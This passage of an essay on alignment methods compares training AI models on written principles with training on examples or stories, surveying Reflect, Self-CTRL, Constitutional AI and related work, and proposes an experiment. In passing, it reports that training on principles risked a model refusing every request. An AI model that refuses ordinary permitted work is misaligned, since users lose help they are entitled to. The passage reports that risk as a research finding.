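The most direct way to study how to instruct machines would be to train some models on stated principles and others on examples or stories illustrating the same principles. Several recent experiments come close to this.

*Reflect* (2026) describes a method that requires no training. A model receives a list of written principles, drafts an answer, critiques the draft against the list and rewrites it. This worked better than standard few-shot prompting, which puts a few examples in the model's instructions, and it was particularly good at preventing rare but serious violations. The comparison favours principles over examples, but the model also got a chance to correct itself, which may explain part of the gain.

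Two other experiments do involve training:

- *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about principles drawn at random from a large pool, and tests them on principles they have not met before. The aim is for a model to follow a new list when it receives one.
- *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when the principles it reports agree with how it actually responds. Agreement improved even for principles left out of training. When the researchers trained the model's behaviour as well as its reports, they had to keep training it to follow ordinary instructions, so that it didn't end up refusing every request.

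Neither compares principles with stories or demonstrations of good conduct, so they show that models can use explicit rules, not that they need them.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment on Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with a written list of principles. A model whose only principle was, roughly, to do what is good for humanity behaved quite well, but more specific principles gave developers better control over particular behaviour.

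One vague sentence can have such a large effect only because the model has already read an enormous amount of human writing about what is good for people. A written principle is a lever in Yudkowsky's sense too. These experiments therefore can't show how much instruction a model would need if, like Byrnes's, it had learned only by watching. To test that, researchers could take three identical copies of a model that has read little moral advice and train one on rules, one on stories that never state the rules, and one on both. They could then compare how the three behave in unfamiliar situations.
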